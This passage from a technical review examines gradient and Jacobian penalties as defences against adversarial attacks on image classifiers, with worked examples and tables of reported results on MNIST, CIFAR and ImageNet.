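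With the ℓ1 norm, x̂ is an FGSM image with budget s. Adding λ times the result of step 5 to the ordinary weight gradient gives the direction of the training step:

(1 − λ/s) ∇_θL(x) + (λ/s) ∇_θL(x̂)

This is training on a mix of clean and attacked images, in which the attacked images have a weight of λ/s. If λ = s, the network trains only on attacked images, as in Lyu and colleagues' method. If λ = s/2, the two kinds count equally. If λ is larger than s, the clean images have a negative weight.

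Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach the same correspondence from the other side in their Proposition 3. They start with the average of the clean loss and the loss after an attack of size ε. By the dual-norm rule, the second of these is about L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖_q, so the average is

L(x) + (ε/2) ‖∇ₓL‖_q

up to terms that shrink faster than ε. Equal shares of clean and attacked images therefore correspond to a penalty weight of ε/2, exactly as in DataGrad.

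Both recipes treat the attacked image as fixed during the weight update, even though the attack depends on the weights. If the attack finds the single worst perturbation, this leaves nothing out of the gradient, because by Danskin's theorem the derivative of the worst-case loss equals the derivative of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) states the theorem for a related problem. With FGSM, the omitted term is also zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in the weights does not flip the sign of a non-zero derivative. Ororbia and colleagues, however, thought the term was generally non-zero when the attacker uses the whole budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried backpropagating through the attack and found no significant difference apart from a longer computation.

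### The DataGrad experiments

Ororbia and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 784 rectified linear units on MNIST, again without information about which pixels are neighbours. They compared DataGrad with ordinary training and with penalties on the weights, and chose settings by accuracy on 10,000 images held out from training. DataGrad with the ℓ1 norm raised clean accuracy from 97.99% to 98.83%. When they attacked each network using the signs of its own gradient, with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 83.74% with DataGrad, 30.05% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights and 10.83% with ordinary training.

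The weight penalty could have done better in that comparison, because Ororbia and colleagues chose its strength for clean accuracy. A setting ten times stronger reached 74.35% accuracy on attacked images computed from the ordinary network. DataGrad reached 94.27% on the same images and also had higher clean accuracy. All of these attacks took a single step, so the results do not show how the networks would fare against PGD.

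The detailed results also let us check whether DataGrad works by penalising the gradient. A finite difference should give nearly the same answer for any sufficiently small step s, so robustness should depend on λ and hardly at all on s. The table gives the accuracy of DataGrad with the ℓ1 norm on images attacked with a budget of 0.1, using attacks computed from the ordinary network.

| λ | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
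|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 14.20% | 59.98% | 70.03% |
| 0.001 | 14.82% | 75.65% | 83.06% |
| 0.01 | 55.16% | 85.78% | 94.27% |

Robustness rises steeply with s in every row. The steps were evidently too large for the finite difference to measure only the slope at the training image, and the best results came when the step was as large as the attack. DataGrad's gains therefore owe a good deal to training on images some distance from the originals, which a purely local penalty would not provide. The top right entry is striking because attacked images had a share of only 0.1% in that mix. A possible reason is that once the network fits the clean images, their weight gradients almost vanish, so a small share of attacked images can steer the training.

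DataGrad with the squared ℓ2 norm did far worse, at 17.61% for λ = 0.01 and s = 0.1. Its direction u is twice the gradient and isn't rescaled to a fixed length, so x̂ barely differs from x when the gradient is small. Attacks without this rescaling were also weak, reducing a network's accuracy to about 92% at worst. Lyu and colleagues rescaled their ℓ2 perturbations to use the full budget, so their training with p = 2 is much stronger.

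Ororbia and colleagues also combined DataGrad with a second task, recognising how far an image had been rotated. This network reached 99.03% accuracy on clean images and 97.50% on attacked ones in the best case. The second task alone gave only 17.20% under attack, even though it added four rotated copies of every training image, so the robustness came mainly from DataGrad.

### Do the penalty and training on attacked images behave alike?

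Unlike these two studies, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared an exact gradient penalty with training on attacked images. They trained convolutional networks with the same six-layer design on CIFAR-10, some with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty, some on equal shares of clean images and one-step attacks, and some with seven-step PGD, using many strengths of each method. For every network they measured clean accuracy, the average size of the input gradient, and vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class changed under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range.

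The penalties and the matching one-step attacks gave nearly the same results on all three measures, as Proposition 3 predicts. Networks with the same average gradient size were about equally vulnerable, however they had been trained, and the PGD networks had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the rest. The choice of norm hardly mattered, because the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across all the networks. The relation between gradient size and vulnerability also kept its shape under other attacks, including DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

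This is good evidence for the equivalence at small budgets. But a budget of 0.5% is about 1.3/255, and attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have a budget of 8/255, about six times as large. The first-order argument should work best for small perturbations, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the equivalence holds at the usual budget.

### Where the first-order step holds

A linear model with one output shows what the expansion leaves out. Let the output be wᵀx, let r be its error, and let the loss be r²/2. As Sabelli explains, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε can shift the output by any amount up to ε‖w‖₂ in either direction. The attacker pushes the output further from its target, so the worst loss is exactly

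½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ½ε²‖w‖₂²

The input gradient is rw, so the first two terms are the loss plus the gradient penalty. The third term is ordinary weight decay, which the first-order argument omits. When the model fits an image perfectly, r is zero and the gradient penalty disappears, but an attack can still raise the loss by ½ε²‖w‖₂². Sabelli proves that with data from a single Gaussian, training on the exact worst case behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a weight decay whose strength adapts during training.

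In a deep network, the slope also changes with the image. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant for all perturbations within the budget. They tested how nearly this holds by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A cosine of 1 means the loss is linear there.

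They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM images and a budget of 8/255. For about 23 epochs, or passes through the training set, the approximation stayed accurate, and PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same moment, the gradients at neighbouring points stopped aligning. The network had become robust to the one perturbation it saw in training by curving the loss surface around it, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Training with ten-step PGD avoided this failure and kept about 50% accuracy under attack.

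The collapse depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion shortened the training step from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopped training before any collapse, accuracy under the full 8/255 attack rose from 36.35% to 45.35%. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the loss is linear, and they argue that random starting points, a popular remedy, help mainly by shortening the average perturbation.

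Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, express the condition as a ratio. For a loss that curves upwards around the image, they show that the best ℓ2 perturbation points along the gradient at the place where it lands:

δ = ε ∇ₓL(x + δ) / ‖∇ₓL(x + δ)‖₂

A single attack step uses the gradient at x. Repeating the step converges on the solution if K = 2ε‖H‖ / ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂ is below 1, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The smaller K is, the less a second step can add. Gradient penalties shrink the denominator, so K rises unless the curvature falls in proportion. When K rises, the approximation that justified the penalty becomes less accurate.

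Mehouachi and Jabari saw the collapse with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels combined with the ℓ∞ norm. But on a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, compared with about 0.13 for the ℓ2 perturbation, so size alone might explain much of the difference.

The collapse is a failure of one-step adversarial training. Training with an explicit gradient penalty doesn't necessarily cause it, because the two methods are equivalent only to first order. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a penalty computed only on clean ImageNet images made a large transformer network reasonably robust to 100-step PGD, with 60% of the compute of three-step adversarial training.

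### Why multi-step adversarial training is different

An attack with several steps recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can exploit changes in the slope that the first-order expansion ignores. It can therefore raise the loss much more than a one-step attack, even when the network's outputs are exactly linear in the input. Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has Jacobian J = diag(1, 10), and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If the errors are 1 and 0.01, the input gradient is (1, 0.1), so a one-step ℓ2 attack moves almost entirely along the first input. With a budget of 0.1, it raises the loss by about 0.11. Using the whole budget on the second input would raise the loss by 0.51.

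The second output is ten times as sensitive, but its error is so small that it adds little to the gradient. After the one-step attack, the errors are about 1.10 and 0.11, and the gradient is about (1.10, 1.10). The next step therefore turns towards the second input, and later steps turn further. A gradient penalty on this image would mostly reduce sensitivity to the first input, although the second is the larger threat.

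Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) generalise this in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Each step of PGD sends a perturbation forwards through the Jacobian and a gradient back through its transpose. Repeating these two operations is also how the power method, the standard way of finding a matrix's largest singular value, works. They prove that training against PGD corresponds to penalising the Jacobian's operator norm, which is the most the network can stretch any perturbation of unit size. For ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ2 distances between outputs, this norm is the Jacobian's largest singular value, 10 in the example.

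The proof assumes that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and attacked outputs, that its step size goes to infinity, and that its budget is small enough for the same rectified linear units to stay active. PGD training with cross-entropy meets these conditions only approximately. But the result explains why an input gradient can be a poor guide to a multi-step attack. The gradient comes from a single backward pass, which generally does not find the direction of greatest stretch.

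In Roth and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at each image were as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also found no advantage for PGD training over gradient penalties, at a much smaller budget. However, they found that on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, gradients were on average only half as large at the images as around them, and they suggest that this may be why training with several attack steps works better in practice.

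## Which derivatives do the later methods penalise, and how are they computed?

As the example with errors of 1 and 0.01 showed, a penalty on the loss gradient can miss the direction in which a network is most sensitive. Most later methods therefore penalise derivatives of the class scores instead. They differ in which combination of scores they differentiate and how they measure the resulting Jacobian, and some penalise the steepest slope in the data as well as the average one. Computing the exact penalty can take far longer than ordinary training, so several methods approximate it.

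### The loss, the scores or the probabilities

A penalty can act on the derivatives of the loss, the probabilities or the raw class scores, which are also called logits. Suppose a network has two pixels and two classes, and the Jacobian of its scores z is

J = [2 1; 0 1]

where each row is the gradient of one score. The first pixel raises only the first score. The second pixel raises both scores equally, so it has no effect on the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

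If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first and second classes, the chain rule gives p₁p₂(2, 0) as the gradient of p₁ and −p₁p₂(2, 0) as the gradient of p₂. If the first class is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −p₂(2, 0). The table shows the size of each derivative when the network is confidently wrong, undecided and confidently right, with the same J in all three cases.

| Derivative of | p₁ = 0.01 | p₁ = 0.5 | p₁ = 0.99 |
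|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Probabilities | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Scores | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Difference between the scores | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A penalty on the loss gradient acts mainly on images that the network gets wrong. A penalty on the probabilities nearly vanishes whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong. With either penalty, the scores can stay steep around a confidently classified image, and an attacker who changes the image enough will reach the region where the probabilities change quickly. A penalty on the scores keeps its full strength everywhere. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) penalises the scores, citing earlier work in which this gave better accuracy on new data than penalising the probabilities.

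For their penalty on the outputs, Seck and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of all entries of the Jacobian. They tested three MNIST networks against FGSM, a weak attack, with a budget of 0.3. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 50, the best network's accuracy under attack rose from about 23% to 45%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 99.4%. The worst network's accuracy under attack rose only from 3% to 6%. Seck and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps but does not make a network robust by itself.

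### Differences between class scores

A penalty on the scores also punishes changes that cannot affect the prediction, such as the effect of the second pixel above. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017, avoids this by penalising the differences between the scores' gradients:

λ Σⱼ,ₖ ‖∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓzₖ‖₂²

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. The reason for using differences comes from the geometry of the decision boundary. If y is the correct class, the boundary with class k lies where z_y = z_k. To first order, its Euclidean distance from the image is

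(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₂

In the example, if the first score leads by 1, the distance is 1/2. Jakubovitz and Giryes prove that the smallest of these distances is at least the margin divided by √2 ‖J‖_F, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the best other score. In the example, this bound is only 0.29, because ‖J‖_F includes the derivatives with respect to the harmless second pixel.

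The cross-Lipschitz penalty gives every pair of classes the same weight, although an attacker who wants to change a correct prediction only has to cross a boundary of the correct class. With ten classes, only nine of the 45 pairs include the correct class. The penalty also leaves out the numerator of the distance. Halving all of a network's scores halves all its gradients without moving any boundary, so the method relies on the cross-entropy loss to keep the scores apart.

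Jakubovitz and Giryes objected that the penalty needs K(K − 1)/2 norms, which is 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But the sum can be simplified. If ḡ is the average of the K gradients and each pair counts once, then

Σⱼ<ₖ ‖∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓzₖ‖₂² = K Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ − ḡ‖₂²

so K gradients are enough. The identity also shows how close the two penalties are. Up to the factor K, the cross-Lipschitz penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with the average gradient subtracted from every row.

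### The Frobenius norm in tests

Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the network's scores, the end-to-end penalty that Gu and Rigazio had considered to require too much computation. They first trained each network normally, then added the penalty in a second phase. On MNIST this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start.

Their main test was the DeepFool attack. The table gives clean accuracy and the average length of the perturbation the attack needed, as a percentage of the image's length.

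| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss gradient | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Frobenius | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Frobenius and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

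The Frobenius penalty nearly tripled the perturbation that DeepFool needed on CIFAR-10 and slightly raised clean accuracy. On MNIST the gain was smaller, and the network made about 70% more mistakes on clean images. The MNIST comparison slightly favours the Frobenius penalty because the two other penalties had no second phase there. With a second phase, they reached 24.0% and 30.0%, which doesn't change the ranking.

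It is less clear why the Frobenius penalty outperforms the cross-Lipschitz penalty by so much, since they differ mainly in how they treat a part of the Jacobian that cannot change the prediction. The choice of penalty weights may explain some of the gap.

These perturbations are also only upper bounds on the smallest ones that would work, because DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundaries by flat surfaces and a better search may find smaller ones. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and JSMA, but not PGD. The Frobenius penalty again did best under FGSM. Under JSMA, which changes one influential pixel at a time, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST.

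They also measured the Jacobian at the images that DeepFool had altered. On MNIST, the penalty reduced its average norm from 0.14 to 0.03 at the clean images and from 0.19 to 0.06 at the altered ones. After this reduction, the norm was still almost twice as large at the altered images as at the clean ones, where training had applied the penalty.

Hoffman and colleagues tested a penalty on the same norm against stronger attacks. Besides the MNIST network described earlier, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In one of these, the penalty reduced the average norm from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout raised the norm to 184.2 and accuracy to 80.7%, so a smaller norm does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

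Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful perturbation and found smaller ones than PGD did. They report that the penalty can typically double the distance needed to fool a network without much loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the penalty also did better than adversarial training, but this was a weak baseline because it used FGSM with budgets of at most 0.01. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD.

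### Spectral and two-to-infinity norms

The Frobenius norm adds up the network's responses in all directions, but an attacker needs only one. Two other norms measure a worst case. The table shows all three norms for the example Jacobian.

| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | Length of the vector of all entries | 2.45 |
| Spectral | Largest change in the scores for an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 | 2.29 |
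| Two-to-infinity | Largest change in the scores for one pixel changed by 1 | 2.00 |

The spectral norm is the largest singular value. Roth and colleagues penalise half its square, times λ, and find it with the power method. Starting from a perturbation v of length 1, the method repeats two steps:

u = Jv / ‖Jv‖₂, then v = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖₂

In the example, if v starts as (0, 1), which is the second pixel alone, the length of Jv is 1.41. It rises to 2.24 after one round and 2.287 after two, almost the true value of 2.288. Neither step requires the whole Jacobian, because automatic differentiation can multiply J or its transpose by a vector with about as much computation as a pass through the network. Roth and colleagues also use a version that moves the image a short distance along v and penalises the squared change in the scores, which they found slightly more stable numerically.

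The spectral norm limits the effect of the worst ℓ2 perturbation to first order, but it weights harmful and harmless changes in the scores equally. In the example, the most-stretched direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which uses much of the perturbation budget on the harmless second pixel, while the most effective attack changes only the first. Subtracting the average gradient from each row, as in the cross-Lipschitz penalty, would correct this.

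For other attack norms, such as ℓ∞, Roth and colleagues replace the spectral norm with the (p, q) operator norm, which is the largest ℓq change in the scores that an ℓp perturbation of size 1 can cause.

The two-to-infinity penalty comes from Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*. They write the Jacobian with one row per pixel and penalise the squared length of the longest row. In the layout used here, with one row per class, this is the longest column. The power method is unreliable for this norm. On the matrix diag(2, 1), it gives 1 instead of 2 for about 30% of random starting points, because it can get stuck on the wrong row. Tsyganov and colleagues instead use random vectors to estimate the length of every row, then pick the row with the largest estimate and compute its length exactly.

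The experiments used a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The attacks were FGSM and PGD with only two steps, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. On TinyImageNet the corresponding figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%, and the spectral norm gave 20.0%.

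The new norm did best in this comparison, but none of these networks is robust. Under a two-step attack with a quarter of the usual budget for small photographs, the best CIFAR-100 network classified about one image in seven correctly. The norm is also a poor match for an ℓ∞ attack, because it limits the effect of changing a single pixel, while the attack changes thousands of pixels at once and their small effects can add up.

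### The average slope or the steepest one

Most of these methods average the penalty over the training images. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, add a second term for the steepest slope. On a batch of n images, their objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ) + ε (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ)‖ + λ maxᵢ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ)‖

The average term is called total variation, a name from image processing, and the maximum term is called Lipschitz regularisation. By the dual-norm rule, ε corresponds to the attack budget. The average term controls how vulnerable a typical image is but can miss a few images with very large gradients, which the maximum term targets.

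The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 penalties. The last column is the median Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation their attacks found.

| Training | Clean error | Mean gradient | Largest gradient | Median perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 1.90 | 85.2 | 0.09 |
| ε = 0.01, no maximum term | 3.58% | 0.59 | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| ε = 0.01, λ = 0.1 | 4.13% | 0.55 | 4.1 | 0.31 |
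| ε = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 5.37% | 1.19 | 32.0 | 0.48 |
| ε = 0.1, λ = 1 | 5.98% | 1.02 | 18.5 | 0.52 |

With ε = 0.01, the maximum term cut the largest gradient by a factor of eight but hardly changed the median perturbation, which is reasonable because the median image is not among the images with the steepest gradients. The term helped the most fragile images a little. The share of images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could flip within a distance of 0.1 fell from 10.0% to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100 the maximum term helped more, raising the median perturbation from 0.086 to 0.112, but it also lowered the mean gradient from 2.86 to 2.10.

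Finlay and colleagues conclude that the median perturbation grows proportionally as the average gradient shrinks. The networks in the last two rows of the table do not fit this rule, because they needed the largest perturbations although their mean gradients were about twice as large as with ε = 0.01. Gradient size at the test images is therefore an incomplete measure of robustness even within this one experiment. All the penalised networks had error rates between 91% and 99% against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 54.2% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

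"Lipschitz regularisation" uses the largest gradient in a batch as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient in the training data can grossly underestimate this constant, and their proof that the method performs well on new data applies to the true constant. Bounds that multiply the norms of the weight matrices overestimate it. For the same networks, they got values of at most 14 from sampled gradients and between 10¹² and 10²³ from the weights.

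Even an exact Lipschitz penalty would count against the ideal robust classifier that Roth and colleagues describe, which is almost constant within each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. These sharp changes would give it a large Lipschitz constant, even though no image lies near them.

### From double backpropagation to random projections

Double backpropagation records its first backward pass so that the second can run back through it. This takes extra time and memory, but the number of passes does not depend on the number of classes, because the loss is a single number.

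A Jacobian has one row per class, and a backward pass can differentiate only one number at a time. Computing the Frobenius penalty exactly therefore takes K backward passes to the input, or 1,000 for each batch on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replace them with a single pass. They draw a random vector u of length 1 with one entry per class, and differentiate the weighted sum of scores u·z. The gradient of this sum is uᵀJ, and they use

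K ‖uᵀJ‖₂²

as an estimate of ‖J‖_F². The table shows why this works for the example Jacobian, using four evenly spaced directions.

| u | uᵀJ | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 2)/√2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 1)/√2 | (−2, 0)/√2 | 2 |

The average squared length is 3, and multiplying by K = 2 gives 6. The exact value is 2² + 1² + 0² + 1² = 6. The same holds when u is uniformly random, for any Jacobian. Expanding the square gives

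‖uᵀJ‖₂² = Σᵢ,ⱼ uᵢuⱼ (JJᵀ)ᵢⱼ

The products uᵢuⱼ with i ≠ j are as often positive as negative, so they average to zero. Each uᵢ² averages 1/K, because the K squares add up to 1 and all have the same average. This leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of JJᵀ, which is ‖J‖_F², divided by K. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random draws is the exact value.

A single estimate can still be far off, and in the example it can lie anywhere between about 1.5 and 10.5. Hoffman and colleagues prove a variance bound which implies that, for ten classes, the standard deviation for one image is at most about 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces the relative error to about 12%, and this error varies from one training step to the next, so it doesn't push the weights in a consistent direction. On MNIST, they found almost no difference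 in accuracy or Jacobian norm between training with the exact penalty and training with one random projection per image.

The randomness of u matters. When Seck and colleagues combined their penalty with adversarial training, they saved time by differentiating the sum of the outputs, which is equivalent to fixing u in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). This is the least useful direction because it penalises all the scores rising together, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and misses one score rising while another falls by the same amount, which can alter the prediction. One network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 95.5% to 96.6%, but differences of this size are within the variation between their runs.

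Random projection can also estimate the cross-Lipschitz penalty with one backward pass. Subtracting the average entry of u from each of its entries removes the part of the gradients that all outputs share. K² times the squared length of the projected gradient then estimates the sum over distinct pairs of outputs.

In *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021) apply random projections on the input side instead. One version of their penalty multiplies the loss gradient by a random matrix before squaring its length. With the scaling they chose, the result equals the ordinary squared gradient length on average, so this version is double backpropagation with added noise. The other uses the gradient at copies of the image with some detail removed by a random projection. They tested both versions on images made to fool the undefended network,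 so the results are weak evidence of robustness to attacks that target the defended one.

### A finite difference along the gradient

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* avoids the second differentiation altogether. Its penalty is the squared norm of the loss gradient, which it estimates by moving the image a short distance h in the steepest direction and measuring how much the loss rises:

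‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)², where d = ∇ₓL(x) / ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂

Each training step works as follows:

1. Backpropagate from the loss to the image to get ∇ₓL(x).
2. Divide the gradient by its length to get d, or set d to zero if the gradient is zero. From here on, treat d as a constant.
3. Run the network on the shifted image x + hd and compute its loss.
4. Subtract the original loss, divide by h and square the result.
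5. Add λ times this value to the ordinary loss and backpropagate to the weights.

Treating the direction d as a constant causes no first-order error. Although d depends on the weights, its length is fixed, so a small change in d is at right angles to the gradient and leaves the loss almost unchanged. For an ℓ∞ attacker, d becomes the signs of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The estimate is then the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient divided by N. DataGrad also compares an image with a shifted copy, but it takes the difference between two weight gradients instead of two losses.

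The approximation also makes the penalty depend on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 along d and a second derivative of 10. With h = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.0205, so the estimated slope is 2.05 instead of 2 and the penalty is 4.20 instead of 4. *Scaleable input gradient regularization* counts this as an advantage, since robustness also requires the gradient to stay small around the image. But a distance of 0.01 is tiny compared with the 1.7 that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 covers on CIFAR-10. The experiments also don't compare the robustness of networks trained with the finite difference and with the exact penalty, so they can't show how much the curvature contributes.

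### What each method costs

The table compares the computation each penalty adds to a training step. The reported times come from different networks and computers, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Penalty | Added work | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient, double backpropagation | One backward pass to the input, then a pass back through it | Slower than the finite difference |
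| Loss gradient, finite difference | One backward pass to the input and one run on a shifted image | 2.5 times ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 1.6 times on ImageNet |
| Frobenius, exact | K backward passes to the input | Grows with the number of classes |
| Frobenius, random projection | One backward pass to the input, then a pass back through it | 1.3 times ordinary training on MNIST, up to 2 times on CIFAR-10 |
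| Spectral | Several products with J and Jᵀ, one after another | About the same as PGD training |
| Two-to-infinity | Five products, four of them in parallel | Little extra time if used every 50 steps |

The finite difference was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10. For comparison, seven-step adversarial training took between five and six times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Speed is the clearest advantage of the less computationally demanding penalties. The spectral penalty lacks this advantage because the rounds of the power method must run in sequence, like the steps of PGD.

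Applying the penalty less often also saves time. Jakubovitz and Giryes apply it only in their second phase, which also lets them start from a network that someone else has trained. Tsyganov and colleagues found that applying theirs once every 50 steps still raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to one percentage point, but they reported only clean accuracy for this schedule.

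## When does a small gradient fail to mean robustness?

A gradient penalty can only make a derivative small at particular images, and a network can satisfy it and still be just as easy to fool. The network may rescale its scores, which shrinks the gradient without moving the decision boundary. Or the gradient may be small at the image but large a short distance away. Attacks that follow the gradient can then fail even though adversarial examples exist, and several early tests of defences gave misleading results for this reason.

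### Rescaling the scores

A linear model can separate two classes with the score s(x) = wᵀx + b, where a positive score means the correct class. If ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a correctly classified image lies at a distance of 2 from the boundary, its score is 2. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes the score and its gradient but does not move the boundary, where s = 0. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to x has length ‖w‖₂ / (1 + e^s).

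| Weight norm (also the score gradient) | Score | Loss gradient | Distance estimated from the score | Distance estimated from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 34 million |

Dividing the weights by ten shrinks the score gradient tenfold, and multiplying them by ten almost eliminates the loss gradient, but neither change affects how easy an image is to attack. Smaller weights reduce a penalty on the score gradient, while either change reduces a penalty on the loss gradient. Once a model classifies every training image correctly with a large enough score, increasing the weights lowers both the loss and the loss-gradient penalty.

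The score divided by the length of its gradient is 2 in every row, the true distance to the boundary. This margin-to-gradient ratio is the first-order estimate that motivated the cross-Lipschitz penalty, and rescaling cannot change it. The last column shows the same kind of estimate for the cross-entropy loss. It is the loss at the boundary, log 2, minus the loss at the image, divided by the length of the loss gradient at the image. For the largest weights this estimate is far too large, because the loss is almost flat at the image but steepens toward the boundary, where its gradient has length 5.

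Trained networks behave the same way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, found that the average gradient of one attack loss was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial examples (2⁻¹) than at the original images (2⁻²⁰).

### Two lower bounds on the distance to an adversarial example

In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman work out what a network needs besides a small gradient to be robust. Let ℓ be a loss with a threshold ℓ₀ below which the prediction is always correct. They use the largest output of any wrong class minus the output of the correct class, for which ℓ₀ = 0.

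If ℓ has the Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation v can raise it by at most L‖v‖. To fool the network, v has to raise the loss from ℓ(x) to at least ℓ₀, so

‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L

This holds however the loss curves, but L is the steepest slope anywhere, so the bound may be far too cautious. The second bound uses the gradient at the image instead and adds an error term. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction, over all images and all perturbations within ε:

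ω(ε) = sup [ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)ᵀv]

By the dual-norm rule, ∇ℓ(x)ᵀv is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*, where the star marks the dual norm. Every perturbation within ε therefore satisfies

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* + ω(ε)

As long as the right-hand side stays below ℓ₀, the prediction cannot change. Rearranging shows that no adversarial example lies closer than ε if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* ≥ ε

Finlay and Oberman conclude from this formula that the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) should be large, and that the gradient and the error of the first-order approximation should be small. Rescaling the weights in either direction breaks one of these conditions. Smaller weights shrink the gap along with the gradient, and larger weights make the error of the cross-entropy approximation large. Ordinary training widens the gap and a penalty reduces the gradient, but neither acts directly on the error, although a finite-difference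 penalty captures a little of it.

L and ω(ε) are too hard to compute exactly for a real network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated them from samples. For their most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the two bounds gave average Euclidean distances of 0.30 and 0.50, while the best attacks needed 0.81. The bounds rely on estimates, so they are not guarantees. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the second bound put one network's error at no more than 55.3%, but attacks raised it to 58.7%. The Lipschitz bound was useless for ℓ∞ attacks because it could not rule out an error of 100% at any distance.

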